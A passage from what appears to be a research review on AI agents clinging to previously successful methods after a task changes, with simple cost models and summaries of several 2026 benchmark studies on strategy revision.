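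Of these, the household cue is the clearest shortcut because it works on most requests and fails when the arrow and the item no longer match. The agents in *Spurious Tool Use* learned a similar association between a tag and web search during training, whereas the household agents could pick theirs up while working. Sliding out the heavy end of the card never worked in LEAF's scene. It may be a habit that works on ordinary cards, but the study didn't test where it came from.

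### When is reusing a method worth it?

One could reply that reusing what worked is usually efficient, and the household task supports this. Suppose an item is equally likely to be in any of six rooms. Searching them in random order takes 3.5 rooms on average. With a cue that is right a fraction r of the time, the robot visits one room if the cue is right and four on average if it is wrong, so the expected number is

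r + 4(1 − r) = 4 − 3r

The cue in the study was right on 20 of 24 requests, so an agent that followed it would search an average of 1.5 rooms per request. Following the cue would take longer than ignoring it only if the cue were wrong more than five times in six.

Trying again after a single failure can also make sense, because the failure may have been a slip. In LEAF, fresh Opus agents with no memory solved 14 of the 57 tasks that the first attempt had failed. Retrying makes less sense after each identical failure, because the trap in the task stays the same.

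How much change an agent can tolerate depends on how quickly it gives up a failed method. Suppose the right method changes once every N tasks, and the agent fails m times before it switches. Each failure costs c minutes, and checking the method before every task would cost k minutes. Reuse then costs mc/N minutes per task, so it is cheaper than checking if

N > mc / k

If a check takes one minute and a failure wastes ten, an agent that switches methods after one failure loses less time by reusing its method than by checking, as long as changes come less than once every 10 tasks. If it fails five times before switching, as Astra did on the fourth hard level, changes must come less than once every 50 tasks. An agent that never switches keeps losing time after the first change. Where one mistake ruins the whole job, the loss is so large that checking can be worthwhile even if changes are rare.

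*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) measured the inefficiency of constant checking. Agents had several groups of interchangeable tools, only one of which worked reliably. The reliable group could change without warning after turns 15, 40 and 65. Some models settled into a fixed routine, but GPT-5.5 usually called other groups alongside the reliable one. It finished most of its tasks this way but made many unnecessary calls.

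Ye's accuracy score takes the share of calls that went to the reliable group in each period and multiplies these shares together, so 1 is perfect. GPT-5.5 scored 0.14. When prompted to reuse the tool that had last worked and to switch groups after a failure, it scored 0.86. With the same instructions, DeepSeek V4 Pro improved from 0.38 to 0.74, while two weaker models barely improved. Reuse was efficient for the stronger models once they had a clear rule for when to stop.

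### Agents that do change course

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found in *When Successful Strategies Fail* that strong agents often revise their approach. They took command-line tasks that a model had solved and changed something its solution relied on. For example, a folder that the solution wrote to might become read-only. The goal stayed the same and the task was still possible, but the old solution no longer worked.

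On the easiest of three sets of tasks, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84% to 53% after the change. GPT-5.5 fell from 97% to 75%, and it revised its strategy in 78% of runs. Grok 4.20 recognised the change about as often as GPT-5.5 but revised its strategy in only 47% of runs. The comparison favours GPT-5.5 somewhat, because the researchers kept only changes that GPT-5.5 had solved at least once. When the researchers told the models about the change in advance, the models recovered 72% of their lost success on average. As in LEAF, much of the difficulty was working out what had gone wrong.

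Training can help too. After Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by trial and error on ordinary tasks, it solved 11% of the changed tasks in the test. When they replaced half the training tasks with changed versions, it solved 30% and did no worse on ordinary ones.

In Wang, Lai and colleagues' *AdaExploreBench* (2026), agents have to discover a hidden rule that determines the best action, and part of the rule later changes without warning. Keeping the rule fixed raised scores by 6.2 points on average but made almost no difference to GPT-6 Sol's score. That model scored 62 on a scale where random choice gets 0 and perfect play gets 100, so its main difficulty was finding the rule rather than noticing that it had changed. In a simpler task in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026), both language models and people reversed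 their responses after a single error.

Results from games are less encouraging. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) reports that agents reuse successful strategies more often than people do, and that people try more varied ones. In *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026), agents accumulated memories and reflections over repeated games but did not reliably change how they played.

Xie and colleagues tried to make their robot agents revise failed approaches by adding instructions called LEAF-Lite. After a failure, the agent must write down what it did and change at least one important choice, such as which object to use or where to grasp it. Adjusting only the speed or force doesn't count. The agent must also test its assumptions with small movements and recheck the steps it has finished. With these instructions, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 90% of tasks within three attempts, up from 75%. The researchers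 wrote the instructions after studying failures on the same benchmark, so the gain may be smaller on other tasks. RPent, an existing system that also requires a changed choice on each retry, reached 84% with the same model.
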